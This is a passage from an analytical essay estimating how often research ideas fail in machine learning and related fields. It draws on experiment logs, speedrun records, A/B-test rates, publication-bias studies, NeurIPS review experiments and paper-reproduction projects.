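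This imaginary researcher is probably a better forecaster than the experts in Wen and colleagues' test. To compare them, suppose she forms an impression of how promising each idea is. Her impressions of good and bad ideas follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centers *d* standard deviations apart. She tests every idea that lies more than *t* standard deviations above the center of the bad ones. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, she accepts good and bad ideas with probabilities

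*a* = Φ(*d* − *t*) and *b* = Φ(−*t*).

If she sees one good idea and one bad one, she prefers the good one with probability Φ(*d*/√2). To accept 60% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, she would need *d* = 0.78, and she would then be right on 71% of such pairs. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the accuracy of the experts' majority vote is 63%.

The table shows, for three levels of skill, the share of tested ideas that are good, again starting from 10%. The researcher accepts 30% of bad ideas in the middle column and only 2% in the last column.

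| Accuracy on pairs | Accepts 30% of bad ideas | Accepts 2% of bad ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 10% |
| 63% (top of the experts' interval) | 15% | 24% |
| 71% (the researcher in the example) | 18% | 36% |

The comparison with the experts is rough because their pairs contained a better and a worse method, and both could have been good or bad by some other criterion. But the table shows that a researcher's failure rate depends on how strict she is as well as on how well she forecasts. At 71% accuracy, she fails 82% of the time if she accepts 30% of the bad ideas and 64% of the time if she accepts 2%. However, under the stricter policy she tests only about one in ten of her good ideas.

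Ideas also differ in how much they help, and a researcher may care more about finding a large gain than about avoiding failures. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, use a simple formula for this case. Let *r* be the correlation between forecasts and results, and suppose that both follow bell curves. An idea whose forecast is *x* standard deviations above average then has an expected result *rx* standard deviations above average. Among ten ideas, the highest forecast is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations above average, and so is the highest result. Picking the idea with the highest forecast therefore yields, on average,

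*r* × 1.54 standard deviations,

which is a fraction *r* of the gain from the best idea. The fraction is the same for any number of ideas.

For the human ideas in the prompting trial, the correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.02. Choosing the highest-rated idea would have captured about 2% of the possible gain over an average idea, or 47% at the top of the confidence interval. For ideas written by AI models, the best language model that Bansal and colleagues tested made predictions that had a correlation of 0.70 with the results. But they had asked for half of those ideas to be ones that would make the score worse, which probably made the results easier to predict.

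Imperfect forecasts can still save a lot of time when experiments are slow. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used language models to choose which of an AI agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach the performance that had taken it 24 hours without this selection.

Measuring *a* and *b* for human researchers would require someone to carry out the ideas they reject as well as those they accept. In a similar test by Kanke, AI agents ranked five proposed experiments before a separate system attempted all of them. AI reviewers later valued the agents' first choice most more often than they would have valued a random pick most. But Kanke found no evidence that the agents' first choice was better than the experiment they had written down first. A test of human researchers would need the same comparison, because people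 may also tend to think of their better ideas first.

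## Experiment logs and researchers' own accounts

Few groups will fund tests of ideas they have rejected, but any group can record every idea it does test and the result. Some teams that train language models in public come close to this. Their records cover ordinary research, in which people choose their own ideas and revise them after seeing results, so the objection to one-shot tests does not apply. However, even an open record can leave out many attempts, so the total needed to calculate a failure rate is uncertain.

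### The Marin experiment list

Marin is an open project that trains language models from scratch. According to Marin, all its experiments appear as issues (public discussion threads) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the project shares its mistakes as well as its successes. The full set of issues would be an unusually complete denominator for a failure rate. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a shorter list, generated by a script and then edited by hand. It includes only experiments with at least one run or report, so it omits untried proposals.

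Sixteen entries on the list have a stated conclusion, and in five of them the conclusion was that the change made no major difference or was not worth making. One concerns muP, a published method for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, which the team found "not worth it compared to our heuristic version." The other four concern training data. Developers often switch to better text in the last stage of training, called the cooldown, when they lower the learning rate. Marin's researchers tried adding text from Wikipedia, arXiv (a repository of scientific papers) and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, in a format that keeps headings and lists. None of the three gave a major improvement over the control, and a mixture of formats made no major difference either.

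Five of the sixteen entries failed (31%), but five others could not have failed because they compare options or measure how something behaves. One compares tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads, and one tokenizer had to come out best. The other four cover the learning-rate schedule, ways of extracting text from web pages, a small amount of good data against a large amount of worse data, and the best settings for a standard training algorithm. Each of the remaining eleven entries tests a specific change, and five of them (45%) failed.

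The failure rate rises again if a change must bring a clear gain to count as a success. Training with less precise numbers ran much faster on suitable hardware, but except early in training, it might take longer to reach a given level of performance. The team also adopted z-loss, a penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large, because it seemed harmless. Neither change is a clear gain, so seven of the eleven changes fail by this standard.

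| Counting rule | Failed | Counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry with a stated conclusion | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| Only tests of a specific change | 5 | 11 | 45% |
| The same, with a clear gain required | 7 | 11 | 64% |
| The same, with the three cooldown tests counted as one idea | 5 | 9 | 56% |

The last row treats "add well-formatted, high-quality text during the cooldown" as one idea that the team tried on three websites. Each of the four rules is defensible, but the failure rate can double depending on which one is used.

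About twenty more entries have no stated conclusion. By the first rule, the failure rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 14%, if all of those succeeded, to 69%, if all of them failed. Someone could narrow the range by reading Marin's original issues, which isn't possible with most research groups.

The project as a whole succeeded in spite of these failures, so it would count as one success and no failures if each research direction were counted once. Marin reports that its model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) came from a single continuous run, while the team explored side paths such as short experiments on the cooldown data. The researchers decided on the phases of that run as they went, because their deadlines and the available data kept changing. They then reused most of the recipe for a model four times the size. The recipe mostly transferred, although Marin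 reports that unstable training forced the team to change the larger model partway through.

### A hundred experiments for one model

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a long account of how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. It begins with the complaint that published reports show only what worked. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a model or its training and keep everything else the same. A typical ablation trained a smaller model for about a day and a half on eight processors.

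Ablations and debugging took 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. The first figure includes 46,080 hours spent on a problem that appeared only at full scale and made the team restart after one trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens (units of text). Ablations and debugging therefore used 37% of the total computing time. This share is not a failure rate, because an experiment that confirms an existing choice is still useful.

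Three of the comparisons show why it is hard to calculate a failure rate from such a record. In the first, the team tested five alternatives to its baseline form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to retrieve information from earlier text. Two did worse and the other three did about as well, so the team kept the baseline. In the second, the baseline used one large table of numbers both to read words in and to produce them, and the team tested a model with a separate table for each. That model did worse than the baseline at the same total size and about as well when it was larger.

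The third change stopped the model from attending to unrelated documents in the same training sequence. It made no noticeable difference to the results, apart from a small improvement on one benchmark. The team adopted it anyway because it speeds up training on long texts, which mattered later in the project.

The team therefore tried eight variants and kept one, a failure rate of 88% if success means adoption. None of the eight clearly improved scores at the same size. Neither result is a fair measure of how many of the researchers' ideas were bad, because some variants were there to check a choice the team already expected to keep. If the baseline wins such a check, the researchers' judgment was right.

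Some ideas in these records failed despite a reasonable expectation that they would work. Hugging Face notes that scientific papers seem like ideal training text, but training on them does not produce stronger models and can make small ones worse. It attributes this to the papers being too specialized and written in too narrow a style. Marin also found no major improvement in its cooldown experiment with scientific papers.

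### Can a quick test rule out an idea?

Hugging Face's engineers say that, in their experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, while a change that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it. By contrast, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy writes in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to rule out a failed idea, and that some ideas need several attempts.

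Karpathy's article describes nanochat, a small open program for training language models. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and he matched its performance with nanochat in three hours for about $73. He started from a standard design, tried many changes, and sorted them under the headings "What Worked" and "What Didn't Work", with details in a development log. Wang (2026), in a description of the code, mentions one logged failure, orthogonal initialization, which sets the model's starting numbers so that different directions in its internal space do not interfere with each other.

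The log cannot give a failure rate, because Karpathy recorded only some of the changes he tried. He also describes the results as what happened "out of the box", with at most medium effort, so ideas on the failed list may have needed only better settings. Wang gives an example of an idea that improved with better settings. Nanochat lets each layer of the model mix in some of the original input, in a learned proportion. This proportion originally started at zero, but Karpathy later found that it worked better to start early layers with a larger share than late ones. A log that recorded each version separately would contain one failure and one success for the same idea.

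Another change succeeded later, when someone else made it. The processors that train these models can handle a batch of documents either as separate rows of equal length or as one long sequence. Karpathy had tested the second method, known as varlen, but nanochat still used the first until McCormick (2026) switched it to varlen and cut the training time by 1.8%. Anyone counting successes before then would have had no reason to include varlen.

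The disagreement with Hugging Face is smaller than it looks, because Hugging Face is talking about changes that make a model worse, while many changes in a log like Karpathy's may have made no visible difference. The tests also differ in length. Karpathy does much of his work on small models, the smallest of which trains in about five minutes, and finding no effect after five minutes is much weaker evidence than finding none after a day and a half. He found that many, but not all, of the ideas that work on small models transfer to larger ones, and that settings tuned on small models did not.

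A good idea can also fail a quick test for reasons unrelated to the idea. The post *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months* gives two examples from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In one, a contributor noticed that the program ran slower with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of adjustable number than with 64, probably because of how the processors divide up their memory. An idea that needed eight more of these numbers could have failed for that reason alone. In the other, a weaker starting value for the shortcuts between layers made the model worse early in training but better at the end, so anyone who had stopped the run early to save money would have recorded a failure.

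### Borrowed ideas

Most of the ideas in these three records came from earlier work. Karpathy took most of his improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun code, where they had already helped someone set a speed record. Hugging Face tested forms of attention that other companies were using, and its change to document handling was already part of Meta's Llama 3. Marin's muP and its comparison of model designs also came from published work.

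Before the teams tried these ideas, they had already passed someone else's execution filter and often been published. The filter formula predicts that such ideas do better than new ones. With the figures from the earlier example, half of the borrowed ideas would be good, so failure rates of 45% and 64% are roughly what we would expect. The rate for untested ideas could be much higher.

The formula assumes that an idea is either good or bad, but a borrowed idea can work in one program and fail in another without anyone having made a mistake. Karpathy remarks that some speedrun improvements did not work in nanochat and that the reverse seems to be true as well. The two programs have different goals. The speedrun measures how quickly a model learns to predict text, while nanochat uses a much larger model and has to match GPT-2 on 22 benchmarks.

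Lists of failed ideas save other researchers from repeating the same work, even when they give no failure rate. They may also contain information that successes do not. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry case in which a machine-learning model learned from unpublished failed experiments. The conditions it suggested for making new compounds worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists.

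### What speedrun contestants remember

In early 2024 the speedrun task took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight processors. Contestants had cut this to three minutes by January 2025, two minutes and 20 seconds later that year, and 81.2 seconds by May 2026. Each record comes with code that others can check, but contestants don't have to report failed attempts. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists this survivorship bias among the problems with using the speedrun to compare humans and agents, since both may have tried ideas that failed and went unreported. For one set of agents, the failed attempts are available because Prime Intellect released about 10,000 of their run logs.

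For the human contestants, we have to rely on what they choose to mention. Three students at Yale hold the record of 81.2 seconds. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) writes that they went through "dozens of failed experiments", mainly with training algorithms, schedules and the mathematical functions inside the model. They then found a change to the attention mechanism that let them shorten training by 30 steps, which cut the record by 0.6 seconds, or about 0.7%.

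If "dozens" means at least 24, and each experiment tested a separate idea, at least 96% of the students' ideas failed. But several experiments may have tested the same idea with different settings. With four runs per idea, 24 failed runs would mean six failed ideas and one success, a failure rate of 86%. The students also wrote their account because they had set a record. Teams that spent a term on the speedrun and found nothing have less reason to write about it, so the average contestant probably fails more often than these three did.

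The criterion is also strict, because a speedrun idea has to improve on a program that contestants have collectively tuned for two years. The same change might be a clear improvement to an ordinary program. Students would presumably have had more successes if they had tried their dozens of ideas in early 2024, when the task still took 45 minutes.

One of the main contributors, who works outside AI and took up the speedrun as a hobby, wrote the post about the three months of records. It describes sixteen improvements, most of them the contributor's own, and does not list the ideas that failed. But it advises newcomers to "first have 20 bad ideas" and learn from them. Taken literally, this would be a failure rate of 95%, and it clearly refers to ideas, not runs. However, the number is a figure of speech in advice about how to work, and the contributor did not claim to have counted.

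The reasoning behind the advice is more informative than the number. At first the contributor put a lot of effort into predicting whether each idea would work. Later they asked only whether an idea was plausible, and if it was, they tested it straight away. They had found that they learned most from working out, after a test, why the idea had failed or succeeded. This fits the poor forecasts of the experts in Wen and colleagues' test. If predictions are little better than guesses and a test takes minutes, a researcher gains little by being selective. Her failure rate will then be high because her strategy is sensible, and it would be a mistake to treat the rate as a measure of her judgment.

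### Trials at software companies

Software companies have much more complete records of failure, because many of them try out changes in A/B tests and need a result from every test to decide which version to keep.

*The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas*, by Colson, Sibley and Spiegel, collects the rates that four companies have made public. Microsoft's are the most favorable. Kohavi and Thomke reported in 2017 that about a third of the company's ideas had positive results, a third had no effect and a third had negative results. At the travel site Booking.com, nine ideas in ten failed to improve their target measures. Google reported that as many as 96.1% of its ideas brought no positive result. Netflix "believes" that 90% of its ideas are wrong, so its figure may be an estimate rather than a count.

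Even these rates are probably too kind to the ideas, because some of the winners will have won by luck. The filter formula gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose that a trial detects 80% of the ideas that really help, and that an idea with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement. This is the usual chance of a false positive in the favorable direction when researchers use the 5% standard of significance. If a share *s* of all trials succeed, the share of ideas that really help is

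*p* = (*s* − 0.025) / (0.80 − 0.025),

and the share of winners that really help is 0.80*p*/*s*.

| Company | Trials that succeed | Ideas that really help | Winners that really help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 40% | 95% |
| Booking.com | 10% | 10% | 77% |
| Google | 3.9% | 1.8% | 37% |

The companies may use stricter standards than these, which would leave fewer false winners. But under any fixed standard, a single success is weaker evidence when good ideas are rarer. Under these assumptions, most winners would be false at a success rate like Google's. The same applies to a speedrun contestant or research group that tries dozens of ideas and finds one that works, unless they repeat the successful test.

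Colson and colleagues suggest why success may become rarer as a product matures. They compare a company to a climber who cannot see the summit and can only try small steps in different directions. The closer the climber gets to the top, the fewer of those steps lead up. This would explain why a heavily optimized product has a low success rate even if its engineers are excellent. The four published figures are not enough to confirm this, because the companies may have tested different kinds of changes and counted success differently. But the argument applies equally to machine learning, where a researcher who adopts each improvement as her new baseline makes the next one harder to find.

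It is less clear how closely the companies' ideas resemble research ideas. Colson and colleagues think the published rates mostly reflect changes that are easy to test, such as new page layouts, advertisements and message wording. A new page layout tests a guess about customers, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often a new training method works.

Changes to ranking and recommendation systems, which decide what search results or films a customer sees, are much closer to machine-learning research. Many of these systems are machine-learning models, and an engineer may try to improve one with a new training objective or data source, as a researcher would. The new model is also compared with a baseline that the company has tuned carefully, because its income depends on the system. Colson and colleagues give no separate success rate for these changes, so we do not know whether they succeed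 more or less often than new layouts.

Even with a separate rate, the comparison would need adjusting for when the trial takes place. Engineers usually test a new ranking model on stored data first and drop it if it does worse than the old one, so the live trial comes after the execution filter and is more like a re-test than a first experiment. If nine in ten changes fail at that stage, the failure rate counted from the first experiment must be even higher. However, a model can predict customers' past choices better and still fail to change what they do, a kind of failure that does not apply to most machine-learning research.

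Colson and colleagues also report that managers in companies that do not run trials seem to believe most of their ideas succeed. These managers often judge a project by whether the team finished it on time, or the people who proposed it look for signs that it worked. A researcher who keeps no log and estimates her success rate from memory is in much the same position.

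## How unpublished failures inflate the apparent success rate

Most people know a field only from its papers, and researchers publish their successes far more often than their failures. Suppose 15% of the ideas tried in a field work, and researchers publish 60% of the successes and 2% of the failures. Out of 1,000 ideas, 150 work and 850 fail, so researchers publish 90 successes and 17 failures. Someone who read every paper would think that 84% of ideas work, when the true figure is 15%.

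All 107 papers could be perfectly accurate. The error comes from the 893 results in the file drawer, 833 of which are failures.

### Working back to the true rate

We can also run the filter formula backwards. Publication multiplies the odds that an idea works by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of successes that researchers publish and *b* the share of failures. Dividing by the same ratio recovers the original odds. If *s* is the share of published ideas that work, then

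*p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *b*/*a*.

Anyone can estimate *s* by reading papers, but the true rate *p* also depends on *a* and *b*. A moderate error in *a* changes *p* only slightly. If researchers published 50% or 70% of their successes instead of 60%, the true rate in the example would be 17% or 13%. An error of a few percentage points in *b* changes *p* much more. In the table, *b* varies while *s* stays at 84% and *a* at 60%.

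| Share of failures published (*b*) | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 64% |

The answer is so sensitive to *b* because each published failure represents 100 failures if *b* is 1%, but only 50 if *b* is 2%. Of the two rates, *b* is also the harder to measure, since most failed ideas leave no paper. Measuring it requires a list of studies made before their results were known.

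### Survey experiments with a complete list

Such a list exists for the survey experiments run by Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US program that conducts them for researchers on representative samples of American adults. TESS accepts fewer than a quarter of proposals and requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so a null result is rarely due to a small or careless study.

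*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 TESS studies from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and emailing the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which the search found nothing. By the researchers' own descriptions, 41% of the studies had strong results, 37% mixed results and 22% null results, meaning that the data did not support most of the hypotheses. The researchers had published about 60% of the strong results, 50% of the mixed ones and 20% of the null ones.

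Strong results were therefore about three times as likely to be published as null ones. If we leave out the mixed results, 65% of the completed studies were successes, compared with 85% of the published ones. The published success rate is almost the same in the invented example, even though only 15% of ideas worked there, because *a*/*b* is 30 in the example and about 3 for the survey experiments.

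Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, Franco and colleagues found no significant link between the result and publication. Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written a paper. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. A reader would count those two ideas as successes, although better tests of them had produced null results.

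*Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023) reports a survey of researchers who had applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018. Those with TESS funding had published 75% of their significant results and 46% of their other results. The share of null results that nobody wrote up had fallen from 65% to 28%. Acceptance again seemed not to depend on the outcome, as journals accepted 82% of the submitted papers with significant results and 81% of those without. The journal version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, also concludes that the problem persists but is substantially smaller than before.

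The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies sorted results differently. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was statistically significant, so they had no "mixed" category. If half of the earlier study's mixed results had counted as significant and half as not, its gap in publication rates would have been about 23 percentage points instead of 40, compared with 30 in the later study. By the same calculation, about 40% of the earlier study's non-significant results were never written up, which is still more than the later study's 28%. Researchers therefore probably did become more willing to write up null results, even if the gap in publication rates did not narrow.

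Some fields may publish negative results at the same rate as positive ones. *A Classification Bias and an Exclusion Bias Jointly Overinflated the Estimation* re-examines a claim that researchers on bilingualism were less likely to publish negative results. In the updated data, 33 of 40 abstracts with positive results led to publications, as did 14 of 17 with negative or null results, or about 82% in both cases. When the two rates are equal, the published success rate is the true one.

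### Papers accepted before the results exist

A second way to see the failures that usually go unpublished is to look at Registered Reports. Reviewers judge the question and the planned method, and the journal decides whether to publish before the researchers have results. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, more than 300 journals offered this option by late 2021, mostly in the social and behavioral sciences and neuroscience.

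*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Many Registered Reports repeat earlier experiments, and these repetitions might fail unusually often, but excluding direct repetitions raised the Registered Reports' figure only to 50%.

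Publication bias like that in the survey experiments is too weak to explain this difference. If 44% of hypotheses are right and researchers are three times as likely to publish positive results as negative ones, 70% of published results should be positive. For 96% to be positive, researchers would have to be about 30 times as likely.

Part of the remaining gap may come from researchers trying several analyses until one gives a positive result, which is the bias that Ioannidis's *u* represents. Researchers can also leave failures out of the papers they publish. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study of psychology experiments from TESS, in which about 70% of published reports omitted at least one outcome the researchers had measured. The omitted outcomes were much more likely to be negative. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, in which case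 the 44% would be too low for psychology as a whole. Scheel and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

A register of studies in parapsychology, which investigates claims such as telepathy, shows a similar contrast. *Study preregistration* reports that 16 of 100 hypotheses registered in advance were supported, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in papers without registration. Yet 15 of the 53 registered studies that set out to test a hypothesis had no posted results. A register records plans, so failures can still go unseen unless researchers also report how each study ended.

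### Negative results in machine learning

Machine learning has little of this kind of evidence. Karl and colleagues note that pre-registration has not caught on in the field, despite a workshop on it at NeurIPS, a leading conference. They suspect this is because the field moves too fast and researchers need the freedom to change their plans. A researcher who revises an idea ten times in a week would have to register ten plans or let the first one become irrelevant.

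A few venues publish failures. The NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" presents unexpected negative results, and its 2023 edition was about how large general-purpose models fail. Another workshop collects negative results in language processing. Karl and colleagues reported in 2024 that an online journal for negative results had seen little activity for several years.

These papers can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because researchers choose which failures to submit and nobody knows how many others they left unreported. The workshops also ask for failures that are surprising or instructive. A plausible idea that made no difference, for no identifiable reason, is unlikely to qualify, though this may be the most common kind of failure. Karl and colleagues add that failures of established methods are easier to publish than failures of new ones. Published negative results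 are therefore a poor sample of new ideas that did not work.

The closest thing to a count comes from one specialty, the use of machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 papers in this area, 93% of which claimed to beat traditional numerical methods. The reviewers, McGreivy and Hakim, concluded that researchers almost never publish the cases where machine learning loses. They also judged that 79% of the claims of superiority relied on weak baselines, so many of the wins might not hold up if re-tested.

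Even if we take every claim at face value, we can infer little from the 93% about how often the ideas worked. The true rate would be 82% with the survey experiments' ratio of 3, and 31% with a ratio of 30. Nobody has measured the ratio for this specialty, and a ratio above 30 would put the true rate below 31%.

Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make sense, because finding a report of someone else's failure took more effort than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search many such reports with little effort, which makes the reports more useful. He still opposes publishing every failed attempt, which would make the informative ones hard to find, and suggests separating sound tests that found no effect from flawed or ambiguous ones. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where every AI-generated hypothesis is registered before anyone tests it. This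 would set the denominator of the failure rate in advance, and the same approach could cover human ideas. But as the parapsychology register shows, it would reveal a failure rate only if people also had to report the outcomes.

### Two committees judge the same papers

Conference reviewers further filter the work that researchers do submit. The organizers of NeurIPS have twice tested how consistent reviewers' decisions are by giving a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyze the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the second, from 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions.

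| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |

(The last figure for 2021 includes 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.)

The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. The disagreement rate is higher among accepted papers, because both committees rejected most submissions. In both years, about half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

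Much of the disagreement comes from reviewers' differing opinions. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part reflecting how generous the reviewer was in general, and a part specific to that reviewer's opinion of the paper. After they removed general generosity, the shared part and the opinion part contributed about equally to the variation in scores.

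We can use the 2021 results to estimate *a* and *b* for a single committee, if we simplify by calling each submission either good or bad and assume that the committees made independent errors. On average, each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers, and both accepted 11.2%, so

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = 0.227

*pa*² + (1 − *p*)*b*² = 0.112.

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so we have to assume a value for *p*, the share of submissions that are good. If a quarter of submissions are good, a committee accepts 65% of the good papers and 9% of the bad ones, and 72% of accepted papers are good. If a tenth are good, it accepts 97% of the good papers and 15% of the bad ones, and only 42% of accepted papers are good.

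Authors can also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found where 680 of the papers rejected in 2014 eventually appeared. If a quarter of papers are good and authors submit each paper up to three times, to committees like those of 2021, about 96% of the good papers and 23% of the bad ones are eventually accepted. The share of accepted papers that are good falls from 72% with a single submission to 58%. Resubmitting helps good papers that were unlucky, but it also gets many bad papers accepted because there are more of them to begin with. Readers who see only the final acceptance cannot tell how many attempts it took, and the same is true when developers submit AI-written papers and don't disclose the rejections.

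Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that a more selective conference would choose papers more arbitrarily, while a somewhat less selective one would be about as consistent as the real one. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and agreed on only three.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with later citations. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, they found no significant correlation between scores and citations seven years later, but among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention as well as quality, but this pattern fits the disagreement over special presentations.

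Acceptance is therefore weak evidence about any single idea, but it is more useful for large groups, where unlucky rejections and lucky acceptances partly cancel out. Neither experiment tested whether the committees preferred positive results, so they show how noisy peer review is but not how strongly it favors successes.

### How luck makes reputations

The publication filter also changes how individual researchers look. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each try ten ideas, and every idea has a 10% chance of working no matter who tries it. Under the binomial distribution, about 349 researchers will have no successes, 387 will have one, and 13 will have four or more. Those 13 will have succeeded at least 40% of the time, although they are no better at choosing ideas than anyone else.

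If nobody publishes failures, the 13 researchers look even better, because each has four or more successful papers and no visible failures. Colleagues may well credit them with good taste. Some of the 349 researchers with nothing to publish may leave the field. If all of them left, the remaining researchers would have succeeded with 15% of their ideas on average, so a survey of them would overstate the success rate by half.

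Another way to get four successes is to try more ideas. A researcher who tests 40 ideas, each with the same 10% chance of success, has a 58% chance of at least four successes. Her list of papers would look the same as the list of someone who succeeded with four ideas out of five. The speedrun contributor with most of the sixteen improvements may be an excellent judge of ideas, or may have tested far more of them than other contestants.

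Researchers also tend to overrate their own work. In 2021 the median NeurIPS author estimated that their paper had about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. Cortes and Lawrence think the research community should put less weight on top-conference publications when assessing individuals. The noise in acceptance decisions is one reason to do so, and the unknown number of failed ideas behind each paper is another.

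Some researchers probably choose ideas better than others, but the evidence is indirect. When a NeurIPS author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher about two-thirds of the time. This is better than chance, and even a perfect judge of quality would sometimes have disagreed with the committees because their decisions were inconsistent. But authors were ranking finished papers with known results, which is easier than choosing among untested ideas. Co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

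To separate skill from luck, we could follow the same researchers through a second set of ideas. In the example, the 13 lucky researchers would average one success in their next ten ideas, like everyone else. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 researchers are better at choosing ideas, so that each of their ideas has a 30% chance of success, while everyone else's have a 9% chance. The overall success rate would still be about 10%, but about 26 researchers would have four or more successes, rather than 13. Those 26 would average 2.3 successes in their next ten ideas, because about two-thirds of them would be better choosers.

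Ten ideas are still too few to identify the skilled researchers. About 32 of the 50 would have three successes or fewer and would look ordinary. The difference would be much clearer with 50 ideas each, because about 48 of the skilled researchers would have at least ten successes, compared with about 12 of the other 950. But testing 50 ideas would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work, assuming each took roughly a hundred hours, as in the prompting trial.

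Even a lasting high success rate would not prove that a researcher chooses ideas well. She might have more computing time, better engineers or more patience for tuning. Moniz and colleagues cite research, mostly from the physical and medical sciences, in which the work environment had a crucial effect on how much scientists published. A fairer test would ask several researchers to each pick the most promising from the same pool of ideas, then have a separate team test them all, including those nobody picked.

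## How published improvements fare when re-tested

Conference reviewers rarely have time to run the experiments in the papers they judge, so a published improvement usually rests on its authors' own measurements. When other researchers repeat the work, they may test whether the original code and data give the number in the paper, whether the gain survives against a tuned baseline, or whether it also appears in larger models or on other data. People tend to call the result a replication or a failed replication regardless of which of these was tested.

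Checking whether a reported number can be reproduced is a poor test of whether the idea was good. A useless method's result will reproduce perfectly if the method was compared with a weak baseline, because anyone who repeats the unfair comparison gets the same result, while a good method's result can fail to reproduce because a file is missing. The call for papers for *MLRC 2026*, the NeurIPS track on reproducibility, similarly lists replications of specific claims separately from studies that extend a finding to new settings, datasets or model designs.

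### Does the code give the reported number?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the thirty because the work needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. Six reproduced fully, meaning that every experiment the team completed supported the original conclusion. Five reproduced partly, six failed and five gave no result. Six of the seven papers with both code and data reproduced at least partly, compared with five of the fifteen with data only.

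One of the six failures was DeCAF, a 2014 paper that reused the internal features of a trained image-recognition network for new tasks. Gundersen and colleagues completed one of its four experiments and got a different result. Reusing trained networks this way has since become standard practice, so the failed reproduction was a poor guide to the idea's value.

In an earlier and larger effort, Raff (2019) wrote new code for 255 machine-learning papers and reproduced 162 of them (64%). Gundersen and colleagues think the rate for the whole field is probably lower, because Raff chose papers relevant to his software library and got better at reproducing them as he went.

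AI agents have made much larger reproduction projects possible. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded with 27. But failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the agents often wrote a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, so most of the failures reflect the agents' weaknesses rather than problems with the papers.

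Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv ran an open challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) gives the results for 2,226 papers. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of them and every claim in 266 (12%). It found a falsified or contested claim in 23%.

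That 23% is the closest thing to evidence against the papers, but it is too unreliable to use as a failure rate. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong. The quality of the attempts also varied. Hugging Face awarded a small-scale test half the points of a full reproduction. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena ran a language model on five math problems to test a paper on matching users with suitable AI agents, and expected credit for five small-scale reproductions.

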